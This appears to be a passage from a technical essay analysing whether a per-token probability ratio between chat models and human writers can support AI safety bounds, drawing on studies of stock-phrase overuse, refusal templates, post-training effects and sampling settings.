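### A class of human writers

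Programs that detect AI-generated text also have to compare a model with people, and an essay could come from any of millions of writers. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, therefore replace the single human reference with a class of human sources, each with its own next-token probabilities. They measure the model's separation from the class as

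D₀ = minimum over human sources h of [maximum over contexts and tokens of log(p/h)]

For a given source, the part in brackets is the logarithm of the smallest c that works in every context. D₀ is the minimum of this quantity over sources, so it equals log c for the source that fits the model best.

The smallest possible c depends greatly on what counts as a source. Suppose British writers spell "colour" with a u 99% of the time, American writers do so 1% of the time, and a model does so half the time. If the class contains only these two kinds of writer, the smallest possible c is 0.5/0.01 = 50. If it also contains an even mixture of the two, c can be 1.

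Li and colleagues also relate c to the amount of editing needed to make a model's text statistically identical to a human source's. If p ≤ c · h, the human source can be described as taking each token from the model with probability 1/c and from some other distribution the rest of the time. An editor can therefore match the human source by replacing a random fraction 1 − 1/c of the model's tokens as the model writes, which is two thirds of them for c = 3 and about 9% for c = 1.1. They prove that if the editor replaces a smaller fraction, some detector's error rates approach zero as the text gets longer. The theorem assumes that each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and that any token possible for the model is possible for every human source. Using the detector in the proof also requires knowing the class of human sources, which they say is generally unavailable in practice.

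Comparing the model with a class of sources protects unusual writers from false accusations, but it can weaken a safety argument because the best-fitting source may be an internet troll. The event bound then has to use the troll's rate of harmful text.

### Refuting a value of c

Sampling can show that a proposed c is too small. Choose an opening of k tokens that the model often uses, and collect N independent human replies to the same prompt. If the opening never appears, the sampling formula in the previous section puts its human probability at no more than about 3/N, with 95% confidence. (The 3 is ln(1/0.05), rounded.)

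If the model uses the opening with probability p, the ratio assumption requires p ≤ c^k · h. Since h is at most 3/N,

c ≥ (p · N / 3)^(1/k)

If the model uses a seven-token opening 90% of the time and none of 10,000 people use it, the lower bound on c is 3,000^(1/7), or about 3.1. The model's probability can also be estimated from a sample, since a small error in it barely changes the bound. If the true probability were 0.88 instead of 0.90, the bound would fall only from 3.14 to 3.13.

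The length of the opening affects the bound far more. With the same p and N, a single token would give c ≥ 3,000, while an opening of 20 tokens would give c ≥ 1.5. Doubling the bound for a seven-token opening takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many human replies. The bound is weak because the formula spreads the ratio evenly over all k tokens, when one token may account for nearly all of it.

An analyst can find that token by using human replies that share the first part of the opening. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 people write the first three tokens and none of them continues with the fourth, while the model, given the same three tokens, continues with the fourth 95% of the time. The human probability of the fourth token in that context is then at most 3/500, so c must be at least 158. An analyst who checks all seven positions and reports the one with the largest bound has to correct for the seven checks.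 Replacing 3 with ln(7/0.05), or about 4.9, is enough and lowers the bound to about 96.

Any such result applies to one prompt and one group of writers. That is sufficient for a refutation, because the assumption covers every context.

### Why sampling cannot confirm it

Confirming a value of c requires a lower bound on the human probability of every token in every context. If the model gives a token a probability of one in a million, then confirming c = 10 requires showing that people use it at least once in ten million replies. That takes tens of millions of human replies for one token in one context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible contexts of ten tokens, and the claim is false if the ratio exceeds c in any of them.

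Research on testing the strict form of differential privacy, the two-sided condition described earlier, has reached similar conclusions. In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) found that verifying this property from an algorithm's outputs takes an infeasible number of runs at the parameters people normally use. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) cites a stronger result, that no tester with a finite number of queries exists for the strict form. A privacy engineer can often avoid the problem by reading the algorithm and proving the property. Researchers can inspect p in a similar way when a model's weights are public, but nobody has that kind of access to h.

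### What outsiders can learn from closed models

For many deployed chat models, p is partly hidden as well. Radvand and colleagues report that anyone can compute every probability of an open-weight model such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen or Gemma. Among closed models, they report that OpenAI's and Cohere's chat interfaces and some Gemini models return the logarithms of token probabilities, while Anthropic's Claude does not.

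Users on OpenAI's forum report that the availability of log-probabilities also depends on the model and its settings. *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reports that no reasoning model has offered them since o1-preview. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user gets them from those two models only when reasoning is off and the output doesn't have to follow a fixed format. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that gpt-5.4 returns the 20 most likely tokens at each position with reasoning off, but the same request fails on gpt-5.4-mini. These are users' tests, not official documentation, and such settings change often.

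Refuting c doesn't require log-probabilities, because anyone who can send the same prompt repeatedly can count how often an opening appears. Radvand and colleagues found that their detection test worked nearly as well with 1,000 samples as with exact probabilities in most settings. For a model that reasons before it replies, counting is arguably the better method. Each hidden chain of reasoning leads to different token probabilities for the visible reply, and sampling whole replies averages over those chains, just as a sample of human replies averages over what the writers were thinking.

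Samples are much less informative about rare tokens. If a token never appears in 1,000 replies, its probability under the model is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If people use that token one time in a billion, the data would be consistent with the model using it up to three million times as often as people do.

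## Does chat models' overuse of stock phrases break the bound?

Chat models use some words and phrases so much more often than people do that readers have learned to recognise them. Researchers have measured this overuse by comparing how often a word occurs in two bodies of text, and one of the ratios they found is above 85,000. The bound concerns the probability of a token after the same preceding text, so even a ratio that large doesn't by itself rule out a useful c. Most of these figures prove very little about c, far less than a few simpler observations do.

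### The measurements

An early example was "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and then write new abstracts from its summaries, so that the human and model texts covered the same papers. They identified 21 words, including "delves", "underscores" and "surpasses", that were significantly more common in the model's abstracts than in the human ones. By 2024 the same words had become much more common in published abstracts, for no obvious reason other than the use of language models.

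*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) measured larger effects in fiction. Each model wrote 2,000 stories of up to 1,000 tokens from Reddit writing prompts, and the paper divided the frequency of each word or phrase in those stories by its frequency in human text. In the stories by gemma-3-12b, a small chat model from Google, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text, and "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent. (The paper removed common words before counting phrases, so this one covers "his heart hammered against his ribs".) Models also overuse many of the same words and phrases. For example, "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of the 67 models compared.

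*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compares human and model texts whose topics and genres match more closely. Models continued 500 British texts from their first 500 words. "Testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in the continuations and 7 times per million in the human corpus, a ratio of 32. "A testament to the" occurs 163 times per million in the continuations and never in the human corpus. The phrase comes mostly from chat models and is rare or absent in base models.

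Newer models also overuse particular words. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) examines 20,000 stories from GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a small OLMo model, generated with prompts as plain as "Write a story." The name "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in these stories, about 900 times its rate of 2.7 per million in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. The word "lighthouse" appears in just over half of the stories and is about 550 times as frequent in them as in the novels.

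Ratios for common phrases are necessarily much smaller, because a phrase that people already use often has little room to become more frequent. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared a human and a model corpus of 8 million tokens each. "One of the most", which was among the most frequent four-word phrases, occurred 2,787 times in the model corpus and 870 times in the human one, a ratio of 3.2.

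Models' favourite phrases change from one generation to the next. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and DeepSeek favour "via" and "beyond" in paper titles. *SlopBench* (2026) scored models on sixteen kinds of stock marker. The median model used six of these, including three of the best known, no more often than humans in any type of writing where the benchmark scored them.

Newer models may still be no closer to satisfying the bound, because it covers every token, not just those in listed phrases. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that when models were told to avoid a list of overused names, they repeatedly used other names instead, and the share of names that appear in civil registers fell by more than half. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that most frontier models also use rare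 word combinations more than people do. A list of overused phrases would not include these combinations, since each might occur only once in a corpus.

### How a large overuse can build up from small ratios

Suppose a word first appears in a response as token t. Whether this happens depends only on the first t tokens, so the event bound gives

p(word first appears at token t) ≤ c^t · h(word first appears at token t)

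The model can therefore use the word up to c^t times as often as people do without any per-token ratio exceeding c. One of the t factors comes from the word itself, and the rest come from the tokens before it, which can lead the model into contexts where people would use the word too.

Suppose a story involves seventeen early choices, such as whether it is a fantasy, whether it has a princess and whether she is named in the first paragraph. If, at each choice, the model takes the option that leads towards "Elara" twice as often as people do, it reaches the point where the princess needs a name 2¹⁷, or 131,072, times as often as people. If it then picks "Elara" as often as human writers do at that point, it overuses the name 131,072-fold, although the ratio at each choice never exceeds 2.

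So an R-fold overuse at token t shows only that c is at least R^(1/t):

| Word or phrase | Overuse | Smallest c at token 10 | at token 30 | at token 100 | at token 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Elara" | 85,513 | 3.11 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| "heart hammered ribs" | 1,192 | 2.03 | 1.27 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| "Elias" | 900 | 1.97 | 1.25 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| "testament to" | 32 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

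An 85,513-fold overuse near token 300 rules out only values of c below about 1.04, so it does not undermine a safety argument that assumes c = 2.

Even these values are somewhat generous, because a corpus frequency counts every repetition of a word, while the formula covers only its first appearance. Hamilton and Mimno's figures imply that a story containing the name Elias uses it about six times. The expected-harm corollary applies to total counts, with the number of occurrences replacing harm and the length of the whole response as the exponent. For a 1,000-token response, the "Elara" figure gives c ≥ 1.011.

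However, a small corpus ratio is no evidence that c is small. The factor of 3.2 for "one of the most" is an average over every context in 8 million tokens, so the model could use the phrase at the human rate in most contexts and at a thousand times the human rate in a few.

### Giving people and the model the same context

The exponent disappears if people and the model continue the same contexts in the same proportions. The overuse of the next token is then a weighted average of the per-token ratios in those contexts. Since an average can't exceed its largest value, an R-fold overuse means the ratio is at least R in at least one context.

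For example, suppose a researcher asks 10,000 people and a model to continue the opening "In a village by the sea lived a woman named". None of the people chooses "Elara", but the model chooses it 40% of the time. (These figures are invented.) With 95% confidence, the human probability of "Elara" is at most 3 in 10,000, so the model's probability is at least 1,333 times as high. If "Elara" is a single token, the constant factor c must be at least 1,333.

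If the model's vocabulary splits the name into "El" and "ara", the overuse spreads over two steps. Say the model picks "El" 45% of the time, against 5% for people, a ratio of 9. After "El", the model picks "ara" 89% of the time, while people do so in at most 3 of 500 cases, or 0.6%. This second ratio is at least 148, so c must be at least 148 too.

Comparing two corpora would give a different number. If the model also writes "a woman named" ten times as often as people do, then "a woman named Elara" is at least 13,330 times as frequent in its text as in theirs, but a factor of ten comes from the words before the name.

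The bound can be tested at the start of a response just as well as after a fixed opening, because the prompt is then the whole context. The blog post *ai names* reports asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 a hundred times for the name of a software developer in a novel, with no commentary. All hundred answers were "Marcus Chen", so with 95% confidence, the model's probability for this answer is at least 97%. If "Marcus" is one token and at most 1% of people would answer with a Marcus, c must be at least 97. The post has no human answers to compare, but it would be surprising if many more than 1% of people chose Marcus. For "the protagonist's wife", 80 of the 100 answers were "Eleanor".

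In a similar case, Hamilton and Mimno report that 56% of the stories Claude wrote for them have the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". If one person in 10,000 would choose this title, the model chooses it 5,600 times as often as people do. Spread evenly over about seven tokens, this ratio gives c ≥ 3.4, already more than "Elara" gives at token 10. Human replies that share the first words of the title would raise the bound further, as they did for the seven-token opening in the previous section.

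These cases make small values of c hard to defend, although the human side of each ratio is still a guess. Existing studies come close to measuring it. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares human and model continuations in windows of 12 tokens, and finds that the model overuses some words, such as "revolutionize", that are rare or absent in the human continuations. If each window starts where the shared text ends, a thousandfold overuse implies c ≥ 1.8. Counting only the first token of each continuation would remove the exponent, so the overuse ratio would itself be a lower bound on c.

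Paech and colleagues have also built software that collects suitable contexts. To train a model to avoid stock phrases, the software saves the text that precedes each overused phrase. In their example, the saved text is "Once upon a time, Princess", and training lowers the probability of "Elara" relative to alternatives such as "Nadia" and "Freya". Asking people to continue the same openings would provide an estimate of the human probabilities missing from the ratio.

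The cleaned version of the AI Brown corpus leaves out some of the most direct evidence. Chat models often started with a remark such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style:", which Milička and colleagues removed because it wasn't part of the text. An author would almost never write this after 500 words of an article, but someone asked to continue the article might, so the size of this violation depends on which human text the model is compared with.

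### Problems with the human baseline

A corpus ratio also depends heavily on the human text in the denominator. Dividing Hamilton and Mimno's rates for model stories by their rates for four other kinds of text gives:

| Baseline | "Elara" | "Elias" | "lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published novels | over 24,000 | 900 | 550 |
| Web text, non-fiction | 3,100 | 1,100 | 860 |
| Web text, fiction | 1,000 | 610 | 650 |
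| Stories in OLMo's post-training data | 11 | 46 | 300 |

The ratio for "lighthouse" varies by a factor of three, and the ratio for "Elara" by a factor of more than 2,000. The reason is a floor effect. The rate of "Elara" in novels rounds to 0.0 per million words, which could mean fourteen occurrences in the 287 million words of the collection, or none. A few more or fewer would change the ratio enormously. (The last row isn't a human baseline, since most of those stories derive from logs of ChatGPT conversations.)

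Researchers differ in how they treat phrases that never occur in a human corpus. Paech and colleagues' software lists them separately, while SlopBench gives a marker 50 points out of 100 if it occurs in model text but not in the human corpus. "A testament to the" never occurs in the human corpus of about a million words, so by the sampling formula its rate in human text is at most about 3 per million words. The models' rate is 163 per million, at least roughly 54 times as high.

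Even a count well above zero can be unreliable. A rate of 2.7 per million for "Elias" corresponds to about 775 occurrences across all the novels, and a single novel with a hero named Elias could account for most of them.

For single words, Paech and colleagues took their human baseline from wordfreq, a library of general word frequencies, and found that "stammered" was 2,043 times as frequent in gemma's stories. Part of that ratio comes from genre, because people also write "stammered" more often in fiction than elsewhere. For phrases, the baseline was Reddit fiction and old books from Project Gutenberg, so the figure of 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" is a fairer comparison than the one for "Elara".

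A prompt alone can produce overuse. Massaro also examined a 2022 memoir that ChatGPT wrote about itself, in which "as an AI" occurs 110 times in about 31,000 tokens. In an excerpt of about the same length from a human autobiography, the most frequent three-word phrase, "he could not", occurs 22 times. But a person asked to write an AI's memoir would also use "as an AI" often.

Comparing human and model texts with the same content removes some of these differences. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, had Llama 3 rewrite eight collections of human-written documents and found only modest changes in the curve that relates a word's frequency to its rank. However, this curve would stay the same if "Emma" and "Elara" swapped frequencies, so it can't show whether a model overuses particular words.

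Recent human corpora have the opposite problem, because they contain AI text. According to *The Ghost Couple* (2026), the name "Elara Voss" did not appear before language models and now occurs in more than 62 books on Amazon. As with crowdsourced replies, such text caps the measured ratio. If the model under test wrote one word in a thousand of the baseline, no measured ratio can exceed 1,000. Older corpora avoid this but miss real changes in how people write. SlopBench recommends reporting em dashes separately because they have both the largest gap between models and people and the clearest distortion from the age of the human corpus.

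### Token probabilities under a third model

Some detection research reports ratios for individual tokens, which look closer to what the bound requires. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, had LLaMA3-8B continue news articles from their first 30 tokens. They then used an older model, GPT-J, to compute the probability of each token in the continuations and the human articles. At the 15% of positions in each text where GPT-J gave the actual token the lowest probability, the average probability was 0.0155 in the AI text and 0.0016 in the human text, a ratio of 9.69. At the other positions, the averages were 0.524 and 0.380, a ratio of 1.38.

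The figure of 9.69 doesn't show that c is at least 9.69, because it isn't a per-token ratio. Both averages are of GPT-J's probabilities, not LLaMA's or human ones, and they cover different tokens in different contexts. They show that people choose words with very low probabilities under GPT-J much more often than LLaMA does.

A model could produce such a result without breaking the upper limit. Suppose a model copies the human next-token distribution but drops the rarest words, up to 10% of the probability in each context, and rescales the rest. The dropped words violate the lower limit, but no token's probability rises to more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times its human value. Because the most surprising words disappear from the model's text, the average at the low-probability positions could still rise severalfold.

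The result implies only a weak lower bound on c. GPT-J's average probability at the selected positions is a non-negative function of the text, so the expected-harm corollary applies to it. Its average over the model's texts is therefore at most c^T times its average over human texts. If the continuations are 200 tokens long, a ratio of 9.69 gives c ≥ 1.011.

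## Do refusal templates, post-training and sampling settings break the bound?

An overused stock phrase in the middle of a story is weak evidence about c, because many slightly raised token probabilities earlier in the story can add up to a large overuse. Refusals are a cleaner test because they usually come at the start of a reply, where few earlier tokens can contribute to the overuse.

### Refusal openings

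For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 chat models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused 144 of them without giving a reason, and about 104 of those refusals (72%) were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." So GPT-4o answered about 52% of all the requests with the same ten or so tokens.

Suppose someone collects 50 human replies to each request, and none of the 10,000 replies is that sentence. By the sampling formula, the average human probability of the sentence is then at most 3 in 10,000, so GPT-4o uses it at least 1,733 times as often as people do. The sentence is ten tokens long, so c must be at least 1,733^(1/10), or about 2.1.

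A single token in the sentence may imply a much larger c. GPT-4o refused about 157 requests in all, so at most 157 of its replies are likely to have started with "I'm sorry, I can't". At least 104 of those continued with "assist", which is 66%. People more often say "help" or "do". If 300 people continued the same unfinished replies and none wrote "assist", the human probability would be at most 1%, and c would have to be at least 66. (The human figures are invented in both calculations.)

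The first token of a refusal is limited evidence against the bound, because a token's model-to-human probability ratio can't exceed 1 divided by its human probability. *SDialog* (2025), a paper about a software toolkit, reports that Llama-3 8B starts most of its refusals with "I", while its first tokens on harmless requests vary more. If 10% of human replies start with "I", the ratio for that token is at most 10, even if the model always starts with it.

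If the human text comes from people writing as an assistant, and their instructions include a set refusal sentence, the ratio for that sentence may be close to 1. Developers choose the wording of refusals when they build training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training data that repeats one boilerplate refusal with data that uses 15 handwritten variants, such as "That's not something I can provide guidance on". A model that used all 15 equally often would give each a probability of about 7% when it refuses, so the ratio for its most common sentence would be up to 15 times smaller than with a single template. The variants also made models more willing to answer harmless requests that look harmful. Training only on the explanations that accompany refusals worked even better, so developers have reasons unrelated to the bound to drop the template.

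Newer models have largely stopped using the apologetic template. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with 0–4% for models from early 2026. They list fixed templates only for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, and describe newer models' refusals as more varied.

Part of the change comes from a new kind of training. OpenAI explains that its older models either complied fully or refused with a line such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", which works badly when a request has both harmless and harmful uses. With GPT-5 it introduced safe completions, which give the permissible part of an answer. A strictly unsafe request is still meant to get a clear refusal, with a safer suggestion where possible. GPT-5.3 behaved this way in tests by Li and colleagues. When it didn't comply, it refused explicitly in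 98% of replies, but only 9% of those replies gave no reason. Across all the models, only about 3% of refusals gave an explanation specific to the request before refusing. So these replies still tend to open with a refusal, although the wording varies.

A large c is harder to prove when refusals vary in wording. GPT-5.3 declined 87.5% of the requests. If 10% of people would decline them, the model is 8.75 times as likely as a person to decline in any words. If the first ten tokens determine whether a reply declines, that ratio shows only that c ≥ 1.24. Individual tokens could still have much larger ratios, but an analyst would have to find them.

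The newer style is better evidence against the lower limit. Li and colleagues describe apologies and hedges ("I'm not sure I can…") as typical ways people soften a refusal. They used GPT-5.5 to label the replies, and it found no hedges in roughly 2,460 refusals. With 95% confidence, hedges occur in at most 0.12% of the models' refusals to such requests. If people hedged in 12% of their refusals, the models would hedge at most a hundredth as often, a kind of omission that the upper limit permits.

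Some refusals come from the provider's software rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the two kinds separately. On OR-Bench-Hard, a test of excessive refusal, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. If the service shows a fixed notice whenever it blocks a prompt, an outsider who compares the notice's frequency in replies with its frequency in human text will find a huge ratio that has nothing to do with the model's probabilities.

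A defender of the assumption could also point out that overusing refusals harms nobody, and require the ratio bound only for tokens in harmful replies. The event bound would still hold, because its proof uses only the ratios along the responses in E. But harmful replies also have stock openings, such as "Sure, here is", and the narrower assumption must hold for those too. Whether it does depends on how post-training changes their probabilities.

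### Where post-training moves probability

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. A chat version of Llama 2 answered 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable token, and the researchers checked how the base model ranked that token in the same context. The base model also ranked it first at 77.7% of positions, and second or third at another 14.5%. The remaining positions, which the researchers call shifted, often held words such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot". Two other pairs of models gave similar results, and the differences were largest early in the response.

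Ranks give only a rough idea of ratios. A token that ranks fourth or lower in the base model has a base probability of at most 1/4. If the chat model gives it 90%, the ratio of chat to base probability is at least 3.6, but it could also be a million. The ratio can also exceed a small c at an unshifted position. If post-training raises the base model's most likely token from 5% to 90%, its rank stays the same but the ratio is 18.

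In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), Yang, Li and Holtzman measured how much post-training narrows a model's choices. They used the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy per token, where entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token. The branching factor is 12 for a model that chooses evenly among 12 tokens and 1 for a model that always makes the same choice. They sampled 50 responses per prompt from base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on tasks that ranged from exam questions to stories. The chat models' branching factors were 2 to 5 times lower than the base models' overall, and up to ten times lower at the start of a response (for example, 1.2 instead of 12).

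A fall from 12 to 1.2 is compatible with very different ratios. In each of these cases, the base model's branching factor is 12, and the chat model's is 1.2 because it gives one token 97% or 98% and divides the rest evenly:

| Base model's probabilities | Chat model's favourite | Ratio of chat to base |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens at 8.3% each | Any of the 12 | 11.7 |
| One token at 50%, 36 tokens at 1.4% each | The 50% token | 2.0 |
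| One token at 50%, 36 tokens at 1.4% each | One of the 1.4% tokens | 70 |

So the branching factor shows that chat models concentrate probability, but not how large the largest ratio is.

A few tokens can cause much of this narrowing. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues generated responses with the base version of Llama-3-70B, but had a small chat model supply one word whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then fell towards that of a chat model. This suggests that once a response opens like an assistant's, a base model will continue it much as a chat model would, so the ratios of chat to base probabilities may be small for later tokens.

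Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, causes a large part of the narrowing. In one public series of models, it reduced the branching factor for story writing from 4.05 to 2.35, and later training on preferences between replies reduced it only to 2.17. In the OLMo-2 family, fine-tuning caused a drop of 42.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20.5% for preference training. In the 13-billion-parameter model, preference training had the larger effect, with a drop of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning.

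*A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula from Taylor's KL case to whole responses in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The formula multiplies each response's base probability by e^(score/γ) and rescales. Suppose the base model refuses a request 1% of the time, every refusal scores 1 unit higher than any other reply, and γ is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^10, or about 22,000, so the trained model refuses 99.6% of the time, and each refusal is about 100 times as probable as before.

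However, the formula multiplies all equally rewarded refusals by the same factor, so if the base model refused in many different ways, the trained model would too. A fixed sentence like GPT-4o's must have another cause, such as example replies that contain it or a reward that favours it.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changes next-token probabilities at fewer positions. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way, one using a method called DAPO and the other a more restrictive method called SimpleRL. At each position in the trained models' answers to competition maths problems, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that can't exceed ln 2. It was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average,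 it was highest near the start of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions, so these figures probably understate the changes in chat models, whose developers usually combine both kinds of training.

The few positions that changed had a large effect on accuracy. The researchers inserted tokens from the SimpleRL model into the base model's answers, an average of 38 per answer, or about 4% of the tokens. Accuracy rose from 8% to over 25%, about the level of the SimpleRL model.

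Even at positions with a high divergence, training mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly. More than 80% of DAPO's top choices there were among the base model's top three, but about 5% had a base probability below 0.01. If DAPO gives one such token a probability of 0.6, the ratio is more than 60, which is enough to rule out c = 50 relative to the base model. Such tokens occur at less than 1% of all positions (5% of at most 17%), but an answer of 1,000 tokens could still contain several.

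A large ratio can occur despite a near-zero Jensen–Shannon divergence, just as it can despite a low KL divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence would stay below 0.0004 nats even if training raised a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Meng and colleagues also computed most of their divergences after removing the least probable tokens, as sampling software does. They got similar results with estimates of the full distributions, but the measure isn't designed to detect large ratios on rare tokens.

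In models that reason at length before answering, the differences continue well beyond the opening. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek with much smaller base and chat models from the related Qwen family. The share of positions where the reasoning model's top choice differed from the smaller model's fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose again to about 30%. Many of the differences came at the start of a sentence, with words such as "wait" and "perhaps". The difference in size doesn't explain this, because a small reasoning model trained on similar data agreed with the large one throughout.

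### How far the defence goes

The constant c has to cover the worst token in any context. If the ratio is at most 1.1 at 99% of positions and 100 at the rest, c is 100. The best defence of a small c is that base models are close to human text and that post-training has little effect on most tokens. The studies above support the second claim, at least for typical responses, but neither claim covers the worst token.

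A bound that treats the few positions with large deviations separately from the rest could be far tighter than one based on c alone. In a 20-token reply with a ratio of 100 at one position and 1.1 at the other 19, the sequence ratio is 100 × 1.1¹⁹, or about 612. The event bound with c = 100 allows a ratio of up to 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰.

To rely on the figure of 612, though, a developer would have to show that no harmful reply contains more than one such position. None of these studies shows this, because they average over ordinary queries, stories and maths problems, while the replies that matter for safety are rare and may follow unusual prompts.

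Base models are close to human text only on average. For a rare word, the base model's probability can be many times the human one, and any increase from post-training multiplies that ratio.

### Temperature, truncation and greedy decoding

The software that picks tokens usually adjusts the model's probabilities first. Tan and colleagues call such an adjustment a sampling adaptor and note that it generally changes the model's distribution. A safety argument about a deployed model has to use the adjusted probabilities, since those determine what users see.

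To isolate the effect of the settings, suppose the model matches the human reference exactly, so that c = 1 before any adjustment. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.7 turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. The highest probability rises by 15%, and the lowest falls by almost half.

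Truncation removes improbable tokens and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches a threshold such as 0.9. Greedy decoding takes only the most probable token. In each case, the ratio for the surviving tokens is 1 divided by the share of human probability they together held before truncation.

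The effect depends on the context. The last column of this table is for an open-ended context, in which one token has a probability of 2% and 49,000 others share the rest equally:

| Setting | 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become | Largest ratio | Largest ratio in the open-ended context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.69, 0.26, 0.05 | 1.15 | 14 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.52, 0.33, 0.16 | 1.57 | 1.02 |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.9 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
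| Top-k sampling with k = 2 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.11 | 50 |
| Greedy decoding | 1, 0, 0 | 1.67 | 50 |

Nucleus sampling has the most predictable effect, because it never removes more than 10% of the probability at this threshold. For a temperature τ below 1 and a vocabulary of V tokens, the ratio can't exceed V^(1/τ − 1), which is about 103 for τ = 0.7 and 50,000 tokens. Temperatures above 1 raise the probability of rare tokens, so no such limit holds for every human distribution. If the first context also had a fourth token with a probability of one in a billion, a temperature of 1.5 would make it about 727 times as probable.

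The two-sided assumption fails when truncation removes a token that people sometimes use. The model's probability for that token is then zero, which is below h/c for every c, and the KL divergence from human to model is infinite. Meng and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence partly because it stays finite in such cases.

The one-sided assumption is also hard to satisfy under greedy decoding. The chosen token has a probability of 1, so its ratio is 1 divided by its human probability. With c = 2, at least half of writers would have to choose the same token as the model at every position. Few contexts in ordinary prose are that predictable. Chat models have the same problem even without greedy decoding, because they often give one token nearly all the probability. If a chat model gives a token 97%, c = 2 requires at least 48.5% of writers to choose it.

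Truncation can make the upper limit easier to satisfy for a model that doesn't copy people exactly. In the first section's two-token counterexample, nucleus sampling at 0.9 removes the rare token b, and the largest ratio falls from a million to almost exactly 1. Truncation also removes many words that people never use but a base model still gives a little probability.

Sampling settings matter less for chat models, because post-training has already concentrated their probabilities. If a chat model gives its most likely token 97%, greedy decoding raises that to 100%, a factor of only about 1.03. Yang and colleagues found a related difference in accuracy on science and maths questions. They switched from truncated sampling at a temperature of 0.7 or lower (by default 0.6, with nucleus sampling at 0.9) to plain sampling at a temperature of 1. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.9% for the chat version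 of Llama-3-70B, and from 78.0% to 63.5% for the base version. The gap was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where the chat model lost 12.5 percentage points and the base model 17.

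## Why does the bound say nothing about long responses?

Even if a chat model kept every per-token ratio small, the event bound would rule out nothing for most of its responses. The bound multiplies an event's human probability by c once per token, and current responses have hundreds or thousands of tokens.

### The length at which the bound reaches 1

The event bound is p(E | x) ≤ c^T · h(E | x). No probability exceeds 1 anyway, so the bound is vacuous once its right-hand side reaches 1. In logarithms, that happens when

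T · log c = −log h(E | x)

The right-hand side is the surprisal of E under the human reference. Each token uses up log c of this surprisal, so the bound becomes vacuous at a length of

T = (surprisal of E) / log c

An event that people produce in one response out of a million has a surprisal of 13.8 nats. At c = 2, each token uses up 0.69 nats, and the bound reaches 1 after about 20 tokens, or roughly one sentence. The same division gives the other lengths:

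| Human frequency of E | Surprisal (nats) | c = 2 | c = 1.1 | c = 1.01 | c = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 6.9 | 10 tokens | 72 | 694 | 6,910 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 20 | 145 | 1,390 | 13,800 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 30 | 217 | 2,080 | 20,700 |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 40 | 290 | 2,780 | 27,600 |

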